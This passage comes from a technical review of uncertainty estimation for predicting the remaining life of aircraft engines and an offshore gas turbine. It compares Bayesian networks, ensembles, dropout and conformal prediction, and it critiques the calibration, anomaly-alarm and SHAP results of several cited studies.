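where y is the true remaining life. The first term penalizes a wide spread, and the second penalizes an error that is large compared with the stated spread. Suppose a prediction misses by 10 cycles. Without the constant, the loss is 3.61 if σ is 5, 2.80 if σ is 10 and 3.12 if σ is 20. The loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error, so the network learns to state a spread close to its typical error on windows of that kind. But it learns this from training engines, on which its errors are usually smaller than on new ones. Basora and colleagues cite evidence that this loss produces overconfident variances, meaning intervals that are too narrow, and also worsens the means.

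A single network of this kind cannot show whether another network that fits the data equally well would have given a different answer. A Bayesian neural network can, because its weights are probability distributions. A prior, p(w), describes which weights are plausible before training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D to give the posterior,

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D),

which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input x then averages over all possible weights:

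p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Practical methods draw a limited number of weight settings, run the network once with each and combine the outputs. The methods differ in how they choose these settings.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually a separate normal distribution for each weight. Every weight then has a mean and a spread to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. Training minimizes

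KL(q ‖ prior) − E[log p(D | w)],

where the expectation is over weights drawn from q. The second term rewards a good fit to the data. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. In the standard algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, each training step draws random weights from q, calculates the loss and adjusts the means and spreads.

If 187,000 weights have these normal distributions, all with the same spread, almost every random draw of all the weights together lies about 432 spreads from the centre (the square root of 187,000). Such distant draws make training noisy. Radial Bayesian networks rescale each draw so that most fall within about two spreads of the centre. Two other variants, Flipout and the local reparametrization trick, keep the original distributions but vary the random draw between the examples in a training batch, which makes learning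 steadier.

In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024), Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues object that Bayes by Backprop fixes the shape of q in advance, although the true posterior may have several separate peaks. They instead train a set of networks together. Training moves each network towards weights that fit the data, while pushing the networks apart so that they do not all settle on the same solution. On simulated C-MAPSS engines, this method learned faster and predicted more accurately than Bayes by Backprop.

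An airline that already has an ordinary network can also build a Bayesian one from it. In *Uncertain RUL prediction for aircraft engines*, Zeng, Tong and colleagues (2026) keep the existing weights fixed as the means and train only the spreads, which halves the number of values to learn. They warn that randomly varying the weights of a non-linear network can bias its predictions even if the original network was unbiased, and they combine three different networks to reduce this bias.

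Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty without distributions over individual weights. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, which discourages reliance on any one of them. The Monte Carlo version also does this during prediction, so 100 passes over the same window use 100 different subsets of the units and produce 100 estimates. Biggio, Wieland and colleagues (2021) explain why these passes approximate a Bayesian network in *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors*. Critics argue that the approximation is poor, partly because the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

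A deep ensemble is several complete networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. It has no explicit prior or posterior, and statisticians disagree about whether it counts as Bayesian.

Some papers on engine life use the word "Bayesian" for something other than these methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* uses it for an output layer that produces a mean and a variance from fixed weights, which makes the model an ordinary heteroscedastic network. *A Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Data Quality Enhancement* (Abderrezek, Ouafek and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian optimization to search for network settings that give accurate predictions and narrow intervals.

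### Splitting the variance

If each pass through the network gives a mean and a variance, the total variance has two parts. For one setting of the weights w, the outputs are μ(w) and σ²(w). By the definition of variance, the expected value of y² under that setting is σ²(w) + μ(w)². Averaged over all settings, this becomes E[σ²] + E[μ²]. The overall mean is E[μ], and subtracting its square gives

Var(y) = E[σ²] + E[μ²] − E[μ]² = E[σ²] + Var(μ).

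The first part, the mean of the variances, is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is the noise and variability that each version of the network predicts in the data. The second part, the variance of the means, is the epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the versions' mean predictions differ.

Suppose five passes for one engine give means of 40, 44, 36, 42 and 38 flights, each with a variance of 25. The means average 40, and their squared distances from 40 are 0, 16, 16, 4 and 4, which average 8. The total variance is therefore 8 + 25 = 33, which gives a standard deviation of 5.7 flights. If the distribution is roughly normal, a 90% interval runs from about 31 to 49 flights. The two parts have to be added as variances, because their standard deviations, 2.8 and 5, do not add up to 5.7.

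If the five means were 40, 60, 20, 50 and 30, the average would still be 40 and the aleatoric variance still 25. The epistemic variance would be 200, and the total standard deviation would rise to 15 flights. An engineer could conclude that the training data contain little information about engines like this one. It is less safe to conclude from a small epistemic variance that the data are sufficient, because five networks trained on the same engines may all have learned the same mistake and agree on a wrong answer.

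### Measuring a stated uncertainty

To check calibration, one compares stated probabilities with what happened. For each probability level pⱼ, such as 10%, 20% and so on, every prediction has a remaining life that the model gives a probability of pⱼ of not exceeding. Let p̂ⱼ be the fraction of true values at or below that point. If the model is well calibrated, p̂ⱼ is close to pⱼ at every level. The root-mean-square calibration error over m levels is

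RMSCE = √[ (1/m) × Σ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)² ].

An RMSCE of 0.05 means that stated and observed fractions typically differ by about five percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If it predicted the fleet's overall distribution of remaining life for every engine, its probabilities would be correct on average, but a planner could not tell which engine to remove first. The other measure is therefore sharpness, the square root of the average predicted variance. Like RMSE, it is in cycles, and a smaller value means narrower intervals.

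The negative log-likelihood combines accuracy, calibration and sharpness in one number, but it penalises a spread that is too narrow more than one that is too wide. In the example with a miss of 10 cycles, halving the ideal σ raised the loss by 0.81, while doubling it raised the loss by 0.32. Ranking models by likelihood therefore favours those that err towards wide intervals.

### Six methods on the same engines

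In 2023, Basora and colleagues, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and Zurich University of Applied Sciences, compared six of these methods on simulated N-CMAPSS engines. They used five of the data sets, D1 to D5, with 33 engines for development and 21 for testing. Each input covered five minutes of flight, with 30 readings of every signal. They capped each engine's remaining-life labels at the value when its fault began.

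All six methods used the same basic convolutional network, which had about 187,000 parameters and detected patterns of several lengths at once. Every version produced a mean and a variance. The researchers tried 60 combinations of settings for each method and then repeated the final training several times. They built each ensemble from five of the heteroscedastic networks. The figures below are averages over the repeated runs, and lower values are better in every column.

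| Method | RMSE (cycles) | NLL | Calibration error | Sharpness (cycles) | Hours per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 8.16 | 2.37 | 0.063 | 10.68 | five heteroscedastic runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 8.47 | 2.40 | 0.071 | 11.28 | 6.2 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 8.28 | 2.52 | 0.049 | 8.73 | 1.4 |
| Radial Bayesian | 8.62 | 3.18 | 0.051 | 9.47 | 6.8 |
| Local reparametrization | 8.55 | 4.55 | 0.076 | 9.03 | 8.7 |
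| Flipout | 8.24 | 5.01 | 0.089 | 8.58 | 20.6 |

The methods are about equally accurate, with less than half a cycle between the best and worst RMSE, but their uncertainty estimates differ more. The plain heteroscedastic network, the only one with no measure of model disagreement, trained fastest and had the lowest calibration error, though its lead over the radial network is within the variation between runs. Flipout had the narrowest intervals and the worst calibration. Ensembles and dropout had the best likelihoods, partly because their intervals were wide. The ensemble's average predicted spread was 10.7 cycles, while its typical error was 8.2.

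Flipout's likelihood is worse than expected from its average interval width. A model with the same RMSE and a constant standard deviation of 8.6 cycles would have an NLL of about 3.5, compared with Flipout's 5.0. By this measure, the variation in Flipout's interval widths from one window to the next made its predictions worse overall. Its worst losses came from very narrow intervals that missed the true value.

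The test set's 144,015 windows come from only 21 engines, and windows from the same engine tend to share the same error, so the table rests on far fewer than 144,015 independent cases. Repeated training shows how much the scores vary between runs, but not how much they would change with other test engines. The researchers also chose their settings by randomly splitting the development engines' windows into training and validation sets. This put nearly identical windows in both sets, so a method that was overconfident about unfamiliar engines could still do well in validation.

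Good average calibration also hid errors in opposite directions. Each simulated engine flew only short, medium or long routes. The heteroscedastic and Bayesian networks were well calibrated on short flights but far overconfident on long ones, even though short flights supplied only 10% of the training windows and long flights supplied 62%. Ensembles and dropout produced intervals that were too wide on short flights.

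Wide intervals often accompanied large errors. When Basora and colleagues kept only the predictions with the smallest predicted variance, the RMSE fell for every method. D4, the only set in which the fan wears out, had the largest average error (11.4 cycles) and the widest average spread (12.9 cycles), but also the lowest calibration error. Its errors and spreads were also the largest on the training engines, so the failure mode itself seems harder to predict.

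### Engines with unfamiliar wear

The most important test for safety involves engines unlike those in the training data. The simulator records the hidden condition of each component, so Basora and colleagues could identify four test engines whose wear had gone beyond anything in the development set: engine 11 in D2 (written D2U11), engines 11 and 12 in D3, and engine 9 in D4 (D4U09). In D2 and D3, the wear affects the efficiency of the high-pressure turbine and both the flow and efficiency of the low-pressure turbine. In D4U09, the unusual wear was in the fan.

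A model with useful epistemic uncertainty should give such engines wide intervals. Instead, all the methods gave slightly lower uncertainty for D2U11, D3U11 and D3U12 than for the other test engines, as measured by entropy, which rises with the predicted variance. The errors for these three engines were large and their calibration was among the worst, especially for the Bayesian and heteroscedastic networks.

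The choice of comparison engines may account for part of this result. The three engines come from the two data sets with the narrowest intervals on average, 7.3 cycles for D2 and 7.7 for D3, while the other test engines include the hard cases in D4. A comparison with ordinary engines from D2 and D3 would be more informative. The entropy comparison also omits D4U09, which came from a set where all the methods gave wide intervals. But the poor calibration of the three engines does not depend on the comparison group, and it means their intervals were too narrow for the networks' errors.

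One likely reason is that different patterns of wear can produce nearly the same readings, so an engine with unusual wear can still give the networks familiar inputs. Measures of disagreement between the networks cannot detect differences that don't appear in those inputs.

A model can also be overconfident when the wear is within the training range, as happened with engine D3U13. The Bayesian networks gave this engine some of the narrowest intervals in the test set, but the intervals missed the true values by enough to account for much of D3's poor likelihood. Basora and colleagues suggest that the networks confused it with a development engine whose wear looked similar but progressed over a different number of cycles. If every version of a network has learned from the same misleading example, drawing more versions will not reveal the error.

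The Bayesian networks also became less well calibrated just before failure, when a planner most needs a reliable estimate. Errors and predicted spreads both shrank as most engines approached failure, but the networks' calibration error and negative log-likelihood rose sharply at the very end. In the 2025 journal version of the study, Basora and colleagues still report both this late miscalibration and the weak performance on unfamiliar engines.

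Overconfidence also weakens corrections based on σ. Della Libera and colleagues propose making estimates more cautious by subtracting p × k × σ, where p is the fraction of held-out predictions that came too late and k sets the strength of the correction. With a mean of 40 flights, σ = 5.7, p = 0.5 and k = 1, the estimate becomes 37.1. If the network overestimates an engine's life by 15 flights but gives a σ of 2, the correction with the same p and k is only one flight. Overconfidence would also make wide intervals less useful as an anomaly alarm, which researchers have tried on an offshore gas turbine.

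### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Wear outside the training range should increase the epistemic part of the variance. Basora and colleagues plotted the epistemic and aleatoric parts for two test engines, D4U07, which was hard to predict, and D5U08, which was easy. In both, aleatoric uncertainty was much larger than epistemic, most clearly in the three Bayesian networks. Aleatoric uncertainty fell as the engines aged, while epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. The split between them barely differed from one engine to the other. Neither engine had wear outside the training range, so the plots do not show whether epistemic uncertainty alone would have flagged such an engine.

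A method's settings can affect how it divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Basora and colleagues' automatic search gave Flipout a weight spread of 0.0002, about a sixth of the value for the other two Bayesian networks. A network whose weights barely vary will give nearly the same mean on every pass, and therefore low epistemic uncertainty, whether or not the data justify it. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2022) found that some methods, including Flipout, gave zero epistemic uncertainty. It also found that the two kinds of uncertainty influenced each other during training and that aleatoric estimates were unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Ensembles separated the two kinds best overall.

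Later results were more negative. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared a wide range of methods, including deep ensembles on a large collection of photographs, and concluded that none separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reached the same conclusion about two standard ways of splitting them. It also proposed an error measure under which each estimate should follow the kind of uncertainty it is named after and not respond to the other.

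The variance formula is an identity that holds for any set of means and variances, but researchers dispute whether its two terms really separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a training fleet contains few engines that fly short routes. Each network fits those engines badly, so it predicts a larger σ² for them. The formula counts this as aleatoric uncertainty, although more data on short routes would reduce it. *Measuring Orthogonality* gives a related example, in which strict regularization, a penalty that keeps a network simple, moves uncertainty from the epistemic part to the aleatoric part.

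Thil, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator*, provide evidence on the other side. They used autoencoders, networks that compress readings and then reconstruct them, to derive indicators of engine health from C-MAPSS data. Their estimates of remaining life became more accurate when they separated the two uncertainties and combined them with the health indicators. This shows that the two numbers contain different useful information, but they could improve the estimates even if they did not separately measure noise and ignorance.

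The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, which a maintenance engineer risks overlooking. *Measuring Orthogonality* points out that the people who use a model often have information that the model lacks. For example, a mechanic who has inspected the turbine blades may be able to rule out half of a prediction interval that more training on the same sensors would not narrow.

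Early in an engine's life, the readings give a network little basis for any particular interval. *Bifurcated Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, by Nappa, Artetxe and Sierra, therefore uses separate methods for healthy and degraded C-MAPSS engines. An autoencoder trained on engines with more than 150 cycles left determines which method applies. If it reconstructs the readings well, the engine counts as healthy, and a Weibull survival model estimates its remaining life based on how much longer engines that have already lasted this long tend to run.

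### Calibration results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies rank the methods differently from the 2023 benchmark. *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* (2026) compared several methods on simulated C-MAPSS engines, using intervals meant to contain the true remaining life 80% of the time. On FD001, Monte Carlo dropout's intervals contained it only 64% of the time. A deep ensemble reached 88%, with intervals averaging 49 cycles wide. On FD002, which has six operating conditions, the ensemble's coverage fell below 80%.

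Dropout was therefore overconfident on FD001, although it had been too cautious in Basora and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies used different networks and data, and the dropout setup also matters. For example, if a dropout network has no variance output, its intervals include only the disagreement between passes and leave out the aleatoric part. In the five-pass example, this would reduce the standard deviation from 5.7 flights to 2.8. An engineer can't assume that intervals are cautious just from knowing which method produced them.

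Reported coverage also needs checking against a paper's other figures. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* reports that its 95% intervals contain the true value 93.5% to 95.2% of the time across the four C-MAPSS subsets. But on FD001, the average stated standard deviation is 8.4 cycles and the RMSE is 16.2. If the errors were roughly normal, 95% intervals calculated from a standard deviation of 8.4 cycles would contain about 69% of the true values. The paper also caps the logarithm of the variance at 3, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.5, so an average of 8.4 should be impossible. Rescaled labels could explain why the average exceeds this cap, but not why the reported coverage is so much higher than 69%.

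### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adjusts intervals using the model's errors on engines that it did not train on. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, were, to their knowledge, the first to apply it to remaining life. The basic version works with any model that gives a single estimate:

1. Train the model on some of the failed engines and set the others aside for calibration.
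2. Run the model on the n calibration cases and record the size of each error.
3. Choose an error rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals. Sort the errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new engine, give the interval from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

Suppose there are 19 calibration engines with one prediction each. For a 90% interval, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the second-largest error. If that error is 22 flights, an engine with an estimate of 41 flights gets an interval from 19 to 63.

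The guarantee assumes that the new engine is exchangeable with the 19 calibration engines, meaning that any ordering of the 20 is equally probable. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so there is an 18 in 20 chance that the error is no larger than q and the interval contains the true life. The guarantee does not require a normal distribution or an accurate model, although a poor model's large errors will make the intervals wide. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with a finite interval requires at least nine calibration engines, and with exactly nine, q is the largest of their errors.

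The basic intervals are all ±22 flights, whether an engine is predicted to last five more flights or 100, even though predictions are usually more accurate near failure. One solution is to train a second model to estimate the size of each prediction's error, then divide each calibration error by its estimate and calculate q from the results. The interval for a new engine then extends q times its estimated error on either side of the prediction.

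Another solution starts from quantile regression, which estimates the ends of the interval directly. To learn the 90% point, training penalizes an output that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is equally far too high. This pushes the output up until about 90% of true values lie below it. Conformalized quantile regression then measures how far the calibration engines' true values fall outside their intervals and uses this to calculate a correction, which widens every interval at both ends. If the original interval is 30 to 50 flights and the correction is 6, the new interval is 24 to 56. In Javanmardi and Hüllermeier's version, the correction can also be negative, which narrows intervals that were too wide.

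Among five conformal variants tested on C-MAPSS with two prediction models and 15 random divisions of the training engines, conformalized quantile regression gave the narrowest intervals on average. In *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals*, the same technique raised the coverage of the paper's own model on FD001 from 59% to the intended 80%, with an average interval width of 34 cycles. The correction moves only the ends of the interval, so the estimates stayed the same.

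### Why an average guarantee can fail for one engine

Readings from successive flights of one engine are not exchangeable, because their order reflects the engine's wear. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier kept each engine's data on one side of the split, but they reserved only 10% of the training data for calibration. In FD001 that is about ten engines with roughly two hundred rows each. These rows contain far less information about a new engine than the same number of rows, each from a different engine, would.

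They also tried giving more weight to calibration rows recorded at a similar age to the test row, reducing the weight by 1% for each cycle of difference. These weighted versions came closest to the intended coverage on average, but the coverage guarantee weakens when the data aren't exchangeable. *Robust uncertainty quantification for online remaining useful life* takes a related approach, using a learned similarity measure to find patterns in the errors.

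A change in operating conditions can make prediction intervals even less reliable. When *Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction with Reliable Prediction Intervals* trained a plain quantile model on FD001 and applied it to FD002 without adjustment, its 80% intervals contained the true remaining life 26% of the time. Coverage was also 26% in the reverse direction. Further training on some labelled engines from the new conditions raised coverage to 81% on FD002 and 60% on FD001. Conformal calibration then raised coverage on FD001 to 91%, but doubled the average interval width from 25 to 50 cycles. Both steps used engines from the new conditions with known failure times, which an airline would not have when it first moved its fleet to new routes.

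Even with perfectly exchangeable engines, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose 90% of a fleet are ordinary engines whose intervals contain the true life 95% of the time, and the other 10% have an unusual fault and coverage of only 45%. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee. But the interval for an engine with the unusual fault is more likely to miss its true life than contain it. Statisticians call this average guarantee marginal coverage. *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction* provides the same guarantee by adding conformal calibration to Monte Carlo dropout.

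In *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, Yang, Wang and Wang (2026) tested 90% prediction intervals for remaining useful life (RUL) on data from ten bearings under changing load and speed. They set the width of the intervals from errors on separate calibration data. The intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time overall, but 66.6% of the time at low load and high speed. In their other tests, losing the raw vibration signal caused the largest failure.

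Taking the operating regime into account when setting the interval width raised coverage at low load and high speed to 94.1%. This adjustment was made after the shortfall in coverage was seen, and the paper presents it only as a reason to plan such calibration in advance. Calibrating by regime requires enough failures in each one. A 90% conformal guarantee requires at least nine exchangeable machines per group. It also requires knowing which group a machine belongs to. Load and speed can be measured in service, but the unusual turbine wear in D2U11, D3U11 and D3U12 was visible only in the simulator's hidden records, and none of the 33 development engines had worn that way.

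## An offshore gas turbine explained with both methods

*Abnormality Detection and Failure Prediction Using Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Nor, Pedapati and colleagues, 2022) combines a Bayesian network with SHAP and applies them to an 18.8-megawatt gas turbine on Petronas's Angsi oil platform in Terengganu, Malaysia. The data cover 98 sensor signals over 8,737 hours, about a year. Because the turbine was well maintained, the data include brief anomalies but no failures. The researchers therefore used the turbine to test an anomaly alarm, and NASA's simulated engines to test predictions of remaining life.

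The gas turbine has two shafts. One carries the gas generator, which consists of a compressor and the turbine that drives it. The hot gas leaving the gas generator spins the power turbine, which is on the other shaft and does the useful work.

Nor and colleagues trained four networks to learn how a healthy turbine behaves, using 6,672 hours of normal running between January and October 2018. The inputs to all four are the power turbine's speed, the fuel flow, and the pressure and temperature of the air entering the compressor. Each network estimates a different reading: the gas generator's speed, the compressor's outlet pressure, or the pressure or temperature of the gas leaving the gas generator.

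### An alarm that watches the spread

Each network is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads 24 hours of data in order and carries information from one hour to the next. One output layer has fixed weights and gives a mean and a standard deviation, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. A second output layer has a probability distribution for each weight and gives the epistemic uncertainty. The alarm uses only the aleatoric uncertainty, which Nor and colleagues expected to stay steady during normal running and to jump when the inputs became abnormal.

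To detect a jump they used CUSUM, a control chart that adds up small excesses over time. Let yᵢ be the predicted spread in hour i, μ and σ the spread's mean and standard deviation, and n the smallest shift of interest, counted in standard deviations. The running sum is

uᵢ = max(0, uᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − μ − ½nσ),

and the alarm sounds when it exceeds C × σ. A similar sum detects falls. Nor and colleagues set the control limit C from healthy data:

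C = (largest healthy spread − mean healthy spread) / standard deviation of the healthy spread.

For the gas generator's speed, the healthy spread averaged 47.92 revolutions per minute, with a maximum of 52.10 and a standard deviation of 1.53. Suppose the chart uses these figures and n = 1. Each hour, any spread above 48.69 adds the excess to a running sum, and the alarm sounds once the sum passes 52.10 − 47.92 = 4.18. A spread of 53 triggers the alarm within one hour, while a constant spread of 50 adds 1.3 an hour and triggers it in the fourth hour.

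| Reading that the network estimates | Mean healthy spread | Largest healthy spread | Control limit C | Events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas generator speed | 47.92 | 52.10 | 2.72 | 2 of 2 |
| Compressor outlet pressure | 82.70 | 87.35 | 2.49 | 1 of 2 |
| Gas generator outlet pressure | 21.46 | 22.90 | 3.07 | 2 of 2 |
| Gas generator outlet temperature | 13.27 | 14.20 | 3.05 | 2 of 2 |

The paper gives the pressures in bar, which cannot be right. The compressor of an industrial gas turbine typically delivers air at about 10 to 25 bar, but the network that predicts its outlet pressure has an RMSE of 702.

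### Two events and eight tests

Nor and colleagues report that the alarm detected seven of eight anomalies. The eight are two events, on the nights of 20 March and 8 April 2018, each counted once for each of four networks. The networks share their inputs, so one bad input reaches all four, and the eight results are not independent. The alarm missed the March event in the network for compressor outlet pressure, because that network's healthy spread varied too much for the event to stand out. Two preprints from September 2021, *Application of Explainable AI (Xai) For Anomaly Detection and Prognostic* and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Anomaly Detection and Prognostic of Gas Turbines*, had reported that the alarm detected every anomaly.

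Both events were null sensor readings. The force plots, which show each input's SHAP value as a coloured bar, point to the power turbine's speed as the abnormal input because its rescaled value was negative. No neural network is needed to detect a power turbine that reads zero while the compressor runs and fuel flows. A simple rule that rejects impossible readings would have found both events in their first hour, whereas the CUSUM alarm sounded in the second hour at the earliest. Nor and colleagues tried to catch the first hour of the missed event by cutting the limit in its chart to a third, but they got many false alarms.

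These tests show that the alarm can respond to a dead sensor, but not whether it would respond to a worn turbine, whose readings drift slowly and stay within their normal ranges. Nor and colleagues recommend trying longer anomalies. An operator would also need the false-alarm rate, which they do not report for the 816 healthy hours in their test set. Even one false alarm per thousand hours would mean about nine a year from each network.

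It's also unclear why aleatoric uncertainty should rise for a null reading. The network learned its spread from healthy hours, and that training doesn't determine what spread it will output for a speed of zero. The alarm also uses a rolling standard deviation. If the window spans several hours, a sudden jump in the predicted mean would raise this figure even if the network predicted no extra noise.

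Epistemic uncertainty should respond to unfamiliar inputs, but in the paper's plots for the simulated engines it stayed at about the same level. Nor and colleagues call this normal because the uncertainty of the weights is fixed once training ends. However, the effect of that uncertainty on the output still depends on the input. If a weight w has a standard deviation of 0.1, w × x has a standard deviation of 0.1 when x = 1 and 1 when x = 10. A constant epistemic uncertainty therefore means the layer did not distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

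### Why SHAP explained only the mean

Nor and colleagues' SHAP software could not process the probabilistic network, so they built an ordinary copy with the same layers. They transferred the weights that produce the mean, but not those that produce the standard deviation, and applied SHAP to the copy. The force plots do not explain why the alarm sounded, because it responded to the spread of the predictions rather than their mean.

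SHAP values for the predicted mean may not reveal which input set off an alarm based on the standard deviation. Suppose a network estimates a mean of 100 − 10x₁ and a standard deviation of 5 + 2x₂, and both inputs average zero in the background data. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ jumps to 6, the standard deviation rises from 5 to 17 and sets off the alarm. The mean stays at 100, and its SHAP values are zero for both inputs, even though x₂ caused the alarm.

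The same workaround could have explained the standard deviation. The fixed-weight layer outputs a standard deviation for each input, so a second copy could have used the weights for the standard deviation instead of those for the mean. In the example, SHAP would then attribute the full rise of 12 to x₂.

In the plots for the gas generator's speed, the power turbine's speed raised the estimate in the hour before the null readings and lowered it during them. A quantity labelled as the gas generator's speed did the same. But the network is supposed to estimate that speed, and the paper does not list it among the inputs. Either the label is wrong, and should perhaps be "fuel flow", or the inputs included the speed the network was supposed to estimate.

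For the other three networks, the contributions of inlet pressure and temperature grew during the null readings. Nor and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the power turbine's speed influenced them. An input's SHAP value can change even if its reading does not, so the inlet pressure may have been steady throughout. For example, in the model f = x₁ × x₂, with a background of 1 for both inputs and x₁ fixed at 2, the SHAP value of x₁ is 1.5 when x₂ is 2 and 0.5 when x₂ is 0.

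### A check that cannot fail

Nor and colleagues also set out to test the quality of their explanations, which earlier work on machine failure had rarely done. For one estimate of the gas generator's outlet temperature, the four SHAP values were 31.46, 11.23, 9.32 and 7.71, which sum to 59.72. The prediction (5,131.426) exceeded the baseline (5,071.702) by 59.724. The researchers took this agreement as confirmation of local accuracy.

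SHAP values add up to this difference by construction, so the check can reveal a software error but not a wrong explanation. A network trained on random numbers would also pass. In this example, the sum came out right even though the paper gives the temperature in kelvin and no metal stays solid at 5,131 kelvin. The prediction must be on another scale or belong to another quantity.

They also checked consistency, the property that links changes in an input's SHAP value to changes in its contribution, by comparing two sets of network weights. Deleting the weights of the gas generator's speed changed the output by 4,666.9 in one network and by 206.5 in the other. The SHAP value was also higher in the first network, at 9.32 against 1.1. With four inputs, consistency requires comparing the contribution across eight combinations of the other three, and they checked only one. SHAP replaces an input's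 reading with background values rather than deleting its weights, which is why the speed's SHAP value could be only 9.32 when deleting its weights changed the output by 4,666.9.

### Choosing inputs for simulated engines

To predict remaining life, Nor and colleagues trained the same type of network on the simulated engines of FD001. Its 17 inputs were the three operating settings and 14 sensors with a steady trend. The researchers ranked these inputs with SHAP, and a new network trained on the top 13 had a lower error.

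| Inputs | RMSE, aleatoric layer (cycles) | RMSE, epistemic layer (cycles) | NASA score, aleatoric layer | NASA score, epistemic layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 17.94 | 18.41 | 1,025 | 1,231 |
| Top 13 | 14.59 | 15.87 | 432 | 595 |

The paper's reported 19% improvement is the fall from 17.94 to 14.59. The September 2021 preprints had reported up to 9%. Nor and colleagues misread the NASA score, in which lower is better. They describe the fall from 1,025 to 432 as a deterioration, although it is a 58% improvement. They then place their 431 at the top of a comparison with three earlier methods that scored 419, 274 and 231, when it is the worst of the four. Their RMSE ranks third.

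Even that comparison is doubtful because they capped remaining life at 50 cycles, while 125 is common for FD001. If the labels were evenly spread between zero and 50, always predicting 25 would give an RMSE of 14.4 cycles, slightly better than the network's 14.59. This benchmark is approximate because the test labels may not be evenly spread, but it shows how easy a cap of 50 makes the task. The cap also limits the score, because when labels and predictions are both between zero and 50, the worst late error adds only 147, whereas with a cap of 125 it could add about 268,000.

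All three operating settings made the final selection, in eighth, ninth and eleventh place, which gives reason to question the ranking. Nor and colleagues found the settings' selection interesting and describe them as important to the prediction. Their summary of FD001 lists two operating conditions, but NASA's catalogue lists one. In the data files, altitude and speed barely vary and the throttle setting is the same in every row. An input that never changes always equals its background value, so its interventional SHAP value must be zero and it cannot rank above a working pressure sensor.

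Preparing the data may have added information about wear to the settings. Nor and colleagues removed noise with singular value decomposition, which expresses a table as a sum of patterns shared by its columns, so that the weakest patterns can be dropped. If they applied it to sensors and settings together, it could have added a trace of the sensors' wear trend to a constant column. If they filled short records with zeros to equalize their lengths, the throttle column would show where the real data began or ended. The network may also have fitted random variation in altitude and speed. Shuffling each setting among engines and measuring the change in error would show whether the network relied on the settings.

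In that case, SHAP would have revealed a flaw in the model, which the researchers interpreted as a finding about engines. The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the simulated damage. Every FD001 engine has a worn high-pressure compressor. The pressure at that compressor's outlet ranked first, but the temperature there ranked sixteenth of 17 and was among the four inputs the researchers removed. As the two-sensor examples showed, a network can ignore a reading that tracks the wear if another reading carries the same information.

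Nor and colleagues based their selection of inputs on engine 1. The SHAP values they plotted for engines 1 and 18 looked similar, and they preferred engine 1 because the spread of the network's predictions shrank as that engine aged. In both their January 2022 preprint and the published article, they introduce the two engines while discussing unusual test data, which suggests that both belong to the test set. If so, they used a test engine to choose the inputs and then measured the improvement on the same set. The effect may be small, since SHAP values do not use the true remaining life and engine 1 is one of 100 engines. A larger gap in the evidence is that they report no comparison with networks that lose four inputs at random, or with the 17-input network retrained from another random start. Either change could also have altered the error.

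The two engines are also their main evidence that aleatoric uncertainty identifies bad predictions. The spread fell for engine 1, which the network predicted well, and rose for engine 18, which it predicted badly. But they picked engine 18 as an example of test data unlike the training data. Plotting spread against error for all 100 test engines would be a fairer test. Thil and colleagues propose judging health indicators in general by how much they improve predictions of remaining life, which is a stricter standard than whether they follow a smooth trend.

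### Fouling injected into the same turbine

In *Linking Thermodynamic Modelling and Explainable AI*, Nor and Muhammad (2026) created artificial failures because they lacked real ones. Their data come from an 18.8-megawatt, twin-shaft turbine on an oil platform and cover 8,737 hours, which matches the Angsi record. They built a thermodynamic model that follows the air from the compressor to the exhaust. It reproduced five quantities from healthy running with an average error of 1.1%. They then changed the model to simulate dirt building up on the compressor blades, known as fouling, from hour 96 to hour 312.

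An LSTM receives one week of five readings: the outside temperature, the compressor's outlet pressure and temperature, and the gas generator's speed and outlet temperature. It predicts a health index for the week that begins 14 days after the start of the input. The index is the power that the compressor consumes, rescaled so that 12,708 kilowatts becomes 0.37 and 13,882 becomes 0.78. Values outside this range count as abnormal. The network predicts a future condition rather than the hours until failure, although Nor and Muhammad describe the result as a prediction of remaining life.

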